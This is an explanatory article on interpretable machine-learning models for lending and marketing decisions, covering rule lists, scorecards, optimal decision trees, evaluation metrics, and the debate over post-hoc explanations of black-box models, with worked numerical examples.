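# Readable Rules or Black-Box Classifiers in Consumer Finance and Marketing

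## What makes a credit or marketing model interpretable?

A credit or marketing model is interpretable, roughly, when a person can see from the model itself how the facts about a customer lead to the prediction, though researchers disagree about what "see" has to mean. Banks, card companies and retailers use statistical models to help make many routine decisions about people. Durand applied discriminant analysis to instalment loans in 1941, and by the 1990s the industry standard in lending was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about an applicant into a probability. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has yet displaced it in regulated retail lending. Marketing departments use similar models to choose whom to call or write to.

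If a lender accepts an applicant who then defaults, it loses much of the money it lent. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses the interest and the applicant loses the loan. Mistakes are cheaper when a bank chooses which customers to phone about a savings product, and the customer rarely learns of them. Calling an uninterested customer wastes a few minutes and some goodwill, while failing to call an interested one may lose a sale.

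Lenders and marketers also have to explain their decisions to different people. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) point out in *How Simple Can It Get?* that a lender who rejects an application eventually has to explain the decision to a customer, auditor or supervisor. In the United States, the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the specific main reasons for the refusal. A bank doesn't send such a notice to customers it leaves out of a phone campaign. In marketing, the people who need to understand the model mostly work for the firm, such as the manager who pays for the campaign or the analyst who has to work out why it failed.

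### From a table of past customers to a decision

Both firms start from tabular data, with one row per customer and one column per recorded fact, such as income or the number of late payments. Another column records whether the customer defaulted, or bought. A learning algorithm searches among models of a chosen form for one whose outputs match that column well, and the firm then checks the model on customers left out of training. For a new applicant, the lender's model estimates the chance of default. The lender then applies a cut-off, for example by refusing everyone above 15%.

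The right cut-off for flagging a person depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, use a weight w for how many times worse it is to miss a person with the outcome than to raise a false alarm. If a person's chance of the outcome is p, the expected harm is w × p if the person is not flagged and 1 − p if they are, so flagging is better once p exceeds 1/(1 + w). This cut-off is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally harmful. A lender who considers one default nine times as harmful as one wrongly refused applicant should refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 10%.

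Some algorithms produce only a yes or a no, without estimating risk. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) warn in *FasterRisk* that such a classifier generally cannot provide good risk estimates afterwards, because it was trained to optimise a single decision point. This matters to a lender who expects to move the cut-off when money gets tighter.

### Five kinds of model that a person can read

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Chen and Rudin learned this one from a bank's campaign to sell term deposits (savings that the customer locks away for a fixed period):

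| Line | Condition | Chance of subscribing | Subscribed | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous campaign succeeded, no credit in default | 65% | 978 | 531 |
| 2 | Aged 60 to 99, no credit in default | 28% | 434 | 1,113 |
| 3 | Aged 17 to 29, no housing loan | 25% | 504 | 1,539 |
| 4 | At least two contacts before this campaign, no housing loan | 23% | 242 | 794 |
| 5 | One contact in this campaign, no housing loan | 14% | 658 | 4,092 |
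| 6 | At least two contacts before this campaign, university-level education | 13% | 108 | 707 |
| 7 | Everyone else | 7% | 2,365 | 31,146 |

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the customer. The order affects what each line means. The 28% on line 2 applies only to older customers whom the previous campaign had not won over, because line 1 covers the others. Since the chances fall from top to bottom, the bank can phone people in this order until its budget runs out.

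A rule set is an unordered collection of rules, and a person who meets any one of them gets the positive prediction. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) gives a one-line credit example in which the risk is high if the applicant has fewer than five accounts, or has at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt. A reader can see at once that this rates someone with six accounts as low risk at any level of debt, which looks odd.

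A decision tree can express the same policy as a branching series of questions. The first question is whether the applicant has fewer than five accounts. If so, the risk is high. If not, the next question is whether the applicant has at least seven. If not, the risk is low, and if so, the risk depends on the debt. Each applicant follows one path from the top of the tree to an end point.

A scorecard adds whole-number points for the conditions that a person meets and compares the total with a cut-off. Liu and colleagues built the following one from the HELOC dataset, about 10,000 anonymised home-equity credit applications that the credit-score company FICO released in 2018:

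| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 79 or below | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or below | +3 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| Months since the latest credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Months since the latest credit inquiry: −8 or less (the code for a missing value) | −4 |

An applicant with a risk estimate of 68, 20 satisfactory accounts and an inquiry this month scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points, which the accompanying table converts to a 75.5% chance of default. With an estimate of 72, the total would be 5 and the chance 50%. The table follows the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 5)/m)), where s is the total and m a scaling number. The printed percentages imply an m of about 2.66, so each extra point multiplies the odds of default by roughly 1.46. All the inputs are yes/no conditions. Binarising, which replaces a continuous value with such a condition,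 makes the sum easy to do in one's head, but it also treats a risk estimate of 71 exactly like one of 79.

An additive model keeps the continuous values. It sums one curve per input, so a graph can show each input's effect. In an invented model with two inputs, every applicant starts at −2.0. The curve for credit use adds nothing at 30% of the limit and 1.1 at 80%. The curve for late payments adds 0.9 three months after the last one and subtracts 0.4 after five years. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit and paid late three months ago totals 0, which the logistic function converts to a 50% chance of default. An applicant who uses 30% and last paid late five years ago totals −2.4, or about an 8% chance. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) applies an additive model called the explainable boosting machine to lending. This model can also include terms for pairs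 of inputs.

Formally, a scorecard is an additive model whose curves each have a few steps with whole-number values. A clerk can add up a scorecard's five small numbers, but an additive model with thirty curves requires a computer, so a finding about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

### Why boosted trees and neural networks resist reading

A gradient-boosted tree model adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person can read any single tree, but a model with 300 trees of 16 end points each has 4,800 end points. Each applicant lands on 300 of them, and the prediction is the sum of 300 small numbers. Income may appear in a hundred of those trees, each time with a different threshold and in combination with different facts, so no single graph shows how income affects the prediction.

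A tree ensemble is hard to interpret because its trees mix inputs, rather than because there are many of them. An explainable boosting machine also has many small trees, but each tree for its main effects uses only one input, so all the trees for income add up to one curve. Neural networks mix inputs even more thoroughly, through many layers of weighted sums, and the intermediate values usually don't correspond to anything a loan officer has a name for.

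In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that it would be quite readable if the company published it.

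### Accuracy, AUC and PR-AUC

Accuracy is the share of people whom a model classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off. It is the most natural measure, but a poor one when few people have the outcome. If 3 borrowers in 100 default, a lender who accepts everybody is 97% accurate without identifying any defaulters. Similarly, 5,289 of the 45,211 bank customers in Chen and Rudin's rule list subscribed, so a model that predicted nobody would subscribe would be 88% accurate.

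| Whom the bank phones | Calls | Subscribers reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 88.3% |
| Line 1 only | 1,509 | 978 (18%) | 89.3% |
| Lines 1 to 6 | 11,700 | 2,924 (55%) | 75.4% |

The last policy finds more than half of the buyers with about a quarter of the calls, yet it is the least accurate of the three. Dash and colleagues ran seven methods on public bank-marketing data and found average accuracies between 87.4% and 90.0%. If their sample held about the same share of subscribers, some of those models were no more accurate than a policy of calling no one.

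AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter or, in marketing, a random buyer above a random non-buyer. It does not depend on a cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, even if its accuracy is high. The bank's rule list has an AUC of about 0.69 on its training data, counting ties as half.

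AUC can also make a model look better than it is when the outcome is very rare. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the frauds and 2% of the honest payments. Its AUC is about 0.94, yet only about 4% of the flagged transactions are frauds. PR-AUC addresses this by averaging precision, the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, over all levels of recall, the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags. For the rule list, precision is 65% at 18% recall, 25% at 55% recall, and 11.7% at 100% recall, when the bank phones everyone.

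A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the outcome's base rate, so a PR-AUC means little without that rate. Lumadjeng and colleagues used four financial datasets with base rates from 0.17% to 22%. Their full formula had a PR-AUC of 0.677 on card fraud, about 400 times the base rate, and 0.380 on credit-card default, less than twice the base rate.

### Three ways to be transparent

Readers may want different things from a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three that writers on the subject often treated as one.

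The strictest standard of interpretability is simulatability, which requires that a person can use the applicant's data and the model to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A five-line scorecard easily meets it. Lipton notes that a large tree is harder to classify, since one applicant's path may be short even though nobody could take in the whole tree.

Decomposability requires that each part of the model, including every input, has a meaning a person can understand. A logistic regression with 60 inputs may pass this test but fail the first test. Lipton warns against reading too much into the parts, because a weight can change when other inputs are added or removed. For example, flu vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

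Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on one solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Such a guarantee reassures an analyst who must retrain the model every quarter, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender rejected them.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies decision trees as simulatable, and logistic regression and explainable boosting machines as decomposable. It classifies k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent.

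*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and nests the three, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't seem to hold for every model. One of the datasets in Lumadjeng and colleagues' work has anonymised inputs, which are mathematical blends of the original facts about each payment. Anyone could add up a scorecard built on them, but no line of it would mean anything. The HELOC scorecard has a milder form of the problem. Its heaviest input, the external risk estimate, is itself a summary of other risk information, so the applicant can follow the addition but still cannot see where the 68 came from.

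### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

All three notions apply to the model that makes the prediction. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a black box's prediction that a second method produces after training. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, estimate how much each input contributed to one prediction. In a scorecard, the applicant's points are the calculation. With boosted trees and SHAP, the explanation is separate from the model, so its fidelity matters, meaning how closely it reproduces the model's outputs. Rudin points out that an explanation can have high fidelity and still rely on different inputs than the model does.

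Lipton sees some merit in explaining a model's decisions afterwards. A firm can keep its most accurate model, and people also explain their own decisions this way. A loan officer who gives reasons for a refusal is not reporting what went on in their brain. He adds that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, whether they come from people or software.

### The same label on models of very different size

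A model can be a rule list or a formula and still be hard to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds no universal agreement on what makes a model interpretable, only general agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they are small. Lipton goes further, arguing that none of these forms is interpretable in itself and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

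Lumadjeng and colleagues show that a model can be transparent but hard to read. They trained a classifier on loan data and obtained a single equation that multiplies all 42 inputs together, each raised to its own fitted power, such as 1.19 for interest received. An auditor with a calculator could check any prediction, but few people could tell from the equation what kind of borrower it marks as risky. A version with seven inputs can be described in a sentence that starts by predicting default when total interest received and the time since the last payment are high.

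Rule sets vary just as much in size, which Dash and colleagues measure as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. On the bank-marketing data, their own method averaged 9.9 by this count with 90.0% accuracy, while RIPPER, an older rule learner, averaged 56.4 with 89.9% accuracy.

Rudin cites, as a rough limit, the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The bank's rule list, with six rules and a default, is within that limit. An additive model with thirty curves exceeds it, but each curve is easier to read on its own than line 5 of the rule list, which readers can understand only if they remember the four lines above it.

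## How is a rule list learned from customer data?

To learn a rule list, an algorithm chooses a few conditions, puts them in order and attaches a prediction to each. A list limited to about seven lines has little room for a badly chosen condition. There are also many possible lists, since 100 candidate rules can form about 9 billion ordered lists of five. Learning methods differ in how many of these lists they search and in how they measure a list's quality.

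Invented data on 100 past borrowers illustrate the differences. The lender knows whether each borrower uses most of their card limit (U) and whether they recently missed a payment (M).

| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and M | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| M only | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| U only | 30 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Neither | 40 | 3 | 37 | 7.5% |
| All | 100 | 32 | 68 | 32% |

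A lender who accepted all of them would make 32 mistakes.

### Greedy growth and pruning

The oldest approach is called greedy because it takes the condition that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's default rate. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 if half of the group defaults. For all 100 borrowers it is 0.435. Splitting them by missed payments lowers the average impurity to 0.332, while splitting them by card use lowers it only to 0.396, so CART splits on missed payments first. It then splits each group in the same way until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size. Afterwards it works from the bottom of the tree up, pruning branches that don't improve its predictions on data held back from training.

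People have built rule lists in the same top-down way since the 1980s, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). In a common version, separate-and-conquer, the algorithm learns one rule, removes the people it covers and learns the next rule from the rest. Suppose the algorithm always picks the group with the highest default rate. On the 100 borrowers it starts with "U and M" (70%), and among the remaining 80 it picks "M" (60%). No other group is more likely to default than to repay, so it stops. Its two rules make the same predictions as the single rule "M".

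Pruning can remove waste of this kind. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, grows rules, prunes them and then tries to improve them locally (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*). But pruning cannot repair a bad first choice. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the borrowers with A default, as do half of those without it, and the same is true of B. Neither fact looks useful alone, so a greedy algorithm may start with a third fact that is weakly linked to default by chance. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some data a purely greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss, while one built by looking a few levels ahead is almost perfect.

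This also happens outside constructed proofs. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) trained several methods on every possible final board in noughts and crosses to tell whether X had won. Eight rules are enough for this task, one for each line of three. CART reached 90% accuracy and C5.0, another greedy tree method, reached 94%, while their proposed Bayesian method found the eight rules. Greedy trees can also be larger than necessary. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, CART built a tree with 16 end points, while a method that optimises the whole tree at once needed 9.

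### CORELS and the provably best list

CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues wrote, searches for the best possible list and proves that it has found it. It scores a list by

R = error + λ × K,

where error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules (not counting the final "else") and λ is a small penalty that the user sets. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as getting another 1% of the data wrong. In the example, a rule therefore has to correct more than one borrower's prediction to pay for itself.

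The search starts with the empty list, which predicts that everyone repays and scores 0.32. It then tries each candidate rule as a first line. "If M, predict default; else repay" is wrong about the 10 borrowers who missed a payment but repaid, and about the 12 who defaulted without missing one. Its score is 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23, the best so far.

CORELS can skip most of the remaining lists because a borrower stops at the first line that fits, so later lines cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first k lines make a share e of mistakes on the people they capture, then every list that starts with those lines scores at least e + λk. Once this lower bound reaches the best score found so far, the program can discard all those lists together.

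CORELS always gives a line the majority outcome of the people it captures, so a list that starts with high card use (U) would begin "if U predict repay". This line makes 23 mistakes, so the list has a penalized error of at least 0.23 + 0.01 = 0.24 whatever follows. That is worse than 0.23, so CORELS discards it. Starting with "if U predict default" would be wrong about the 27 borrowers with high card use who repaid, which raises the minimum to 0.28. With 100 candidate rules, ruling out one first line removes about 91 million lists of up to five rules.

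Angelino and colleagues derive several more bounds:

- A list can only improve by growing if its bound plus another λ is still below the best score, because any longer list has to pay for at least one more rule.
- Each rule in an optimal list must capture at least a share λ of the data. Otherwise, deleting it would save more than it could cost.
- "M, then U" and "U, then M" capture the same 60 borrowers and leave the same 40, so whatever comes next works equally well after either. The program keeps only the better order, which here is "M, then U", with 19 mistakes against 27.
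- No model can separate people whose recorded facts are identical. In the example this makes 6 + 4 + 9 + 3 = 22 mistakes unavoidable.

In the example, the last of these means that a list with two rules scores at least 0.22 + 0.02 = 0.24, so the one-rule list, with a lower score of 0.23, is the best possible.

The program keeps unfinished lists in a queue, and once the queue is empty, it has proved that the best list it found is the best possible. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that, given enough time and memory, the order in which the program takes lists from the queue affects its speed but not its answer. On data with thousands of people and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds but needed about ten minutes to prove that it was the best.

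The proof lets a lender rule out an incomplete search as the cause of a disappointing list. But it covers only the candidate rules, training data and λ that the program received. If the lender left out the right income cut-off, CORELS will find the best list that doesn't use it.

### Same accuracy, different ranking

CORELS's score counts right and wrong predictions but doesn't measure how well the model ranks people by risk. Suppose another model uses each of the four groups' default rates as the predicted risk for that group. At a 50% cut-off, it refuses the same 30 borrowers as the one-rule list, so its accuracy is also 78%, but it ranks borrowers better.

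Pairing each of the 32 defaulters with each of the 68 borrowers who repaid gives 2,176 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which a model ranks the defaulter higher, with ties counted as half. The one-rule list ranks the defaulter higher in 20 × 58 = 1,160 pairs and ties 896, so its AUC is 1,608 / 2,176 = 0.74. The four-group model ranks the defaulter higher in 1,549 pairs and ties 408, so its AUC is 1,753 / 2,176 = 0.81.

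| Model | Accuracy | AUC | CORELS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 68% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| M, else | 78% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| M, else U, else | 78% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Each of the four groups separately | 78% | 0.81 | 0.25 |

All of these models can be written as a rule list with a risk on each line. CORELS ranks the last two below the one-rule list because their extra rules don't change any yes-or-no prediction.

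This matters to the lender from the previous section, who counts a default as nine wrong refusals and so refuses everyone with a risk above 10%. Under the one-rule list, borrowers without a missed payment have a risk of 12 in 70, or 17%, so this lender would have to refuse everybody. The total harm would be 68 units, one for each good borrower. The four-group model lets the lender accept the 40 borrowers with a risk of 7.5%, which reduces the harm to 3 × 9 + 31 = 58. If the lender followed the one-rule list's own yes-or-no predictions, the harm would be 12 × 9 + 10 = 118.

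### Bayesian rule lists

Bayesian rule lists, the method of Letham and colleagues, attach a risk to each line and judge a list by how probable it makes the outcomes in the data. Training has four steps:

1. A rule-mining program collects every combination of conditions that covers enough people and isn't too long. For a model of stroke risk in 12,586 patients, Letham and colleagues required a rule to cover at least 10% of the patients and use at most two conditions. This cut the possible combinations of 4,148 medical facts to about 2,200 candidate rules.
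2. The user states, as a prior, roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions each rule should contain. In the stroke model these were three and one.
3. The program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes a small change, which may be to move, add or remove a rule. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable given the data and the prior, but sometimes accepts others, so that it doesn't get stuck. Most of the stroke runs took 50,000 such steps.
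4. It picks one list from those it has visited. The single most probable list is often too short, because there are far fewer short lists than long ones and each one gets a larger share of the prior. The program therefore looks at lists of about average length and chooses the most probable among them.

A line's risk is the default rate among the people assigned to it, after adding one imaginary defaulter and one imaginary non-defaulter. For the list "M, else U, else", this gives (20 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 66%, then 10/32 = 31%, then 4/42 = 10%. The adjustment matters most for small groups, where 3 defaulters out of 3 people would otherwise give a risk of 100%. The program also prints a range for each risk. The top line of the stroke list has a risk of 58.9%, with a range of 53.8% to 63.8%.

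On the 100 borrowers, this method and CORELS can disagree. Leaving aside the prior on length, the outcomes are about four times as probable under "M, else U, else" as under the one-rule list, because it separates a 30% group from a 7.5% group. Splitting the missed-payment group as well would halve the probability, since 70% and 60% are too close to tell apart with 30 people.

The search does not prove that the list it finds is the best one. Averaging the predictions of all the lists the program visited raised the AUC on the stroke data from 0.756 to 0.775, but it leaves no single list to read.

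### Rule sets by column generation

In a rule set the order doesn't matter, so the task is to choose which rules to include. Dash and colleagues limit the total number of rules and conditions, and minimise Hamming loss within that limit. A defaulter whom no rule covers adds 1 to the loss, and a non-defaulter adds 1 for every rule that covers them. The rule "M" alone has a loss of 12 + 10 = 22 on the 100 borrowers. Adding the redundant rule "U and M" leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the loss to 28, because six non-defaulters are counted twice.

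There are too many possible rules to list, so column generation creates rules only when they would help. (Each possible rule is a column in the optimiser's table, not a column of customer data.) The program starts with few rules or none and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it may include a fraction of a rule. The solution gives each defaulter a weight, which is how much the loss would fall if the rules covered that person. The program then looks for a new rule where the total weight of the defaulters it covers is greater than the number of non-defaulters it covers plus a penalty for complexity.

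At the start there are no rules, every defaulter has a weight of 1, and complexity carries no penalty, so a rule's value is the number of non-defaulters it covers minus the number of defaulters. "M" covers 10 non-defaulters and 20 defaulters, which gives −10. "U and M" gives 6 − 14 = −8, and "U" gives 27 − 23 = +4. The program adds "M", and the loss falls from 32 to 22. In the next round, the total weight of the 20 defaulters "M" covers falls to 10, so covering them again lowers a rule's value by less. When no possible rule has a negative value, the easier problem is solved, and no rule set can have a loss below its solution's. The program then chooses the best combination of whole rules it has created. If that combination's loss equals this lower limit, rounded up, it is provably the best.

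Dash and colleagues give up this guarantee for data with more than a couple of thousand rows or a few hundred yes/no columns, so that the program finishes within 10 or 20 minutes. On the largest datasets, it searches for new rules in a random sample of rows and columns.

Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* that existing methods put accuracy first and neglect coverage, the share of cases to which any rule applies. Their two algorithms guarantee a minimum level of coverage, and in their tests average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

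### Scorecards with whole-number points

The simplest way to make a scorecard is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, call this select-regress-and-round. They choose a few inputs, fit the regression, rescale the weights so that the largest is 10, and round them to whole numbers. In their example, the scorecard predicts which defendants will miss a court date. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points, and one earlier missed date adds 6.

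For the 100 borrowers, logistic regression gives a weight of 2.14 to a missed payment and 1.15 to high card use, which become 10 and 5 points. The four groups score 15, 10, 5 and 0, in the correct order of risk, so this two-line scorecard has the same AUC of 0.81 as the four-group model. Its risk estimates are less exact. The regression estimates 75%, 49%, 26% and 10%, where the true rates are 70%, 60%, 30% and 7.5%. High card use multiplies the odds of default by about 1.6 among borrowers who missed a payment and by 5.3 among the others. A rule list can treat these two cases separately, but an additive formula has to use a single number for both.

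Lumadjeng and colleagues derive points from their product formula in much the same way. In their example, the exponents 1.4 for card use, 0.9 for months in work and 0.4 for age become 5, 3 and 1 points. An applicant with high card use and a short time in work, who isn't young, scores 8 against a threshold of 6. They also try a tally, which gives every condition one point. The same applicant scores 2, which reaches the tally's threshold of 2, but the tally gives being young as much weight as high card use.

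Rounding the weights after training can damage a model. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, become 0 and 1, which deletes a condition. SLIM, a method by Ustun and Rudin, avoids this by searching over whole-number weights from the start, with a penalty for each condition, but it optimises only the yes-or-no predictions. Their later method, RiskSLIM, optimises the logistic loss, which rewards good risk estimates.

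Integer-programming software handles curves such as the logistic loss badly, so RiskSLIM, described in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), approximates the loss with straight lines that lie below it. The program finds the whole-number points that minimize the approximation, calculates the true loss of that scorecard, and adds a line that touches the curve there, which brings the approximation closer to the curve. Because the approximation never exceeds the true loss, its minimum is a lower bound on the loss of any scorecard. The program stops when the loss of the best scorecard so far is close enough to that bound.

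FasterRisk, the method by Liu and colleagues that produced the HELOC scorecard in the previous section, gives up the proof for speed. It first finds a good model with few conditions and decimal weights, then collects a pool of different models that are almost as good. For each model, it tries several multipliers before rounding and rounds the weights one at a time. With a multiplier of 5, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 become exactly 2 and 3. The formula that turns points into risk then uses the same multiplier as its scaling number. Within minutes the user has a collection of scorecards and can choose the one whose conditions make most sense to the credit department.

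### Optimal sparse trees and their faster successors

Any rule list is also a lopsided decision tree, so the search for the best tree covers an even larger space. GOSDT (generalised optimal sparse decision trees) minimises error + λ × the number of end points. On the 100 borrowers, a tree that splits only on missed payments scores 0.22 + 0.02 = 0.24.

Once the program has chosen the first question, it can solve the two sides separately. The best tree that starts with M consists of the best tree for the 30 borrowers who missed a payment and the best tree for the other 70. The program solves each group once and stores the answer, because a different sequence of questions can lead to the same group. It also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the score of each group, and drops a question if its lower bound is above another question's upper bound. A user who stops the search early learns how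 far the current tree could be from the best one, according to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020).

Several later methods make this faster by searching less. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a black box, a set of boosted trees, and uses it to guess which cut-offs are worth considering. On FICO's credit data and the COMPAS data, GOSDT with these guesses reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial product for optimal trees. A black box can thus help build a readable model without making decisions about customers.

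Babbar and colleagues noticed that the best trees tend to make greedy choices near the bottom, and that greedy choices do the most damage near the top. Their method, SPLIT, tries all combinations of questions in the top levels, assuming that every choice below will be greedy, and then optimises the lower parts. On a dataset about bicycle hire, SPLIT took about 10 seconds where GOSDT took about 1,000. A variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead only one level at a time and usually finished in about a second. A related program approximates the Rashomon set, which contains all the trees that are nearly as good as the best one. Using it cut the time needed to calculate how much each input matters on the HELOC data from about 93 minutes to 6.

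All these programs need yes/no inputs. ConTree, from 2025, works directly with numbers such as income, but is only practical for trees three or four questions deep. It also finishes optimizing the left side of a tree before it starts on the right. If the user stops it early, the tree may be so lopsided that a greedy one is better, as Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) point out in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*. Their program first follows a greedy ranking of the questions, then allows a few departures from that ranking, then more, until it has tried everything. A user can stop it at any time and have a decent tree. When time was limited, it did better than ConTree on medium-sized datasets with trees four and five questions deep.

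Researchers were still working on larger problems in the second half of 2026. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) applies column generation to trees, and *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives up exactness to handle deeper trees.

### Where the methods break

Most of these programs require someone to binarise income, age and card use first, which means turning them into yes/no conditions such as "income above $50,000". If there are only a few cut-offs, the best rule may not be among the candidates, so a rule list proven optimal for those conditions may not be the best one for the original data. Using every possible cut-off greatly increases the number of conditions. Twenty numeric columns with 100 different values each produce 1,980 yes/no conditions and about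 2 million pairs of them.

Rule-learning methods use shortcuts to choose where to cut a numeric column. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut each column at its median, which is simple but can't single out the 5% of borrowers who are right at their card limit. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) tests several cut-offs per column and keeps at most one for low values and one for high values. A missing value triggers neither, so an applicant who leaves the income field blank gets no points for low or high income. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) warns that narrow intervals produce rules that fit a handful of people by chance, while wide ones make rules imprecise. Wang's method starts with narrow intervals and lets one condition join several of them, such as "aged under 30 or 40 to 50".

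CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of customers, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that it only suits data with few columns, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of columns. Wang reports that a medium-sized dataset can yield millions of rules with at most three conditions.

The usual remedy is to consider only rules that cover at least a minimum share of people. For CORELS this is harmless as long as the minimum is no higher than λ, because an optimal list cannot contain a rule that covers a smaller share than λ. A higher minimum can exclude useful rules. With the 10% minimum that Letham and colleagues used, a warning sign that applies to 2% of borrowers could never become a rule, even if most of them defaulted.

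**Running time.** Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Black boxes can be slow too. On the stroke data, a Bayesian rule list took 21 minutes, logistic regression about 3 seconds, and a random forest (an average of many trees) more than 11 hours. A lender who retrains a model every quarter can wait ten minutes or even overnight, but a search that never finishes is more of a problem. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) sets a time limit, after which the user gets a rule set without a certificate that it is optimal.

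**Rare outcomes.** A method that minimises errors may learn nothing when few people default or buy. In the bank's list of likely subscribers from the previous section, only line 1, with a chance of 65%, is above one half. Lines 2 to 6 would all predict "no", as the final line does, so CORELS's score would penalise them even though they don't reduce errors. Line 1 corrects 978 predictions and makes 531 others wrong, a net gain of 447 among 45,211 customers, or 0.99%. This is slightly less than the 1% penalty for adding a rule when λ = 0.01, so the empty list, which predicts that nobody will subscribe, scores better.

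The remedy is to count some mistakes more heavily than others. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could do this but leave it out, and Dash and colleagues mention the option but don't pursue it. GOSDT accepts any objective that gets worse as either kind of mistake becomes more common, so a user can choose one that suits rare outcomes. Chen and Rudin built this weighting into the method that produced the bank's list. A weight of nine sets the cut-off at 10%, so the customers on all six lines are worth phoning.

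## Why not keep the black box and explain it afterwards?

Learning a good rule list takes time and requires binarising the inputs first. A lender can avoid this work by training boosted trees and attaching a post-hoc explanation to each decision. The usual tools are LIME and SHAP. SHAP is particularly prominent in practice, according to *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025).

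The most prominent criticism of this approach is Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which concerns high-stakes decisions and finding faults in a model. Refusing a loan is clearly a high-stakes decision, while a phone campaign is relevant mainly when an analyst has to find out why it failed.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that if a readable model matched the black box completely, the lender could use that model and throw the black box away. If the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument works well against explanations that imitate a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of a single decision because, as Rudin accepts, the part of a big decision tree that decides one case can be short, although boosted trees have no such short path.

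An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that neither the explanation nor the model can then be trusted. The lender can find these mismatches by comparing the two outputs for each applicant, but it is harder to find cases where the outputs match and the reasons differ. Suppose the black box assigns each of the four groups of borrowers in the previous section that group's default rate, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. The explanation "refuse if the borrower missed a payment (M)" then matches all 100 decisions, although the model's predictions also depend on high card use (U). If the lender lowers the cut-off to 10%, it also refuses the 30 borrowers who have high card use but no missed payment, and the agreement drops to 70%.

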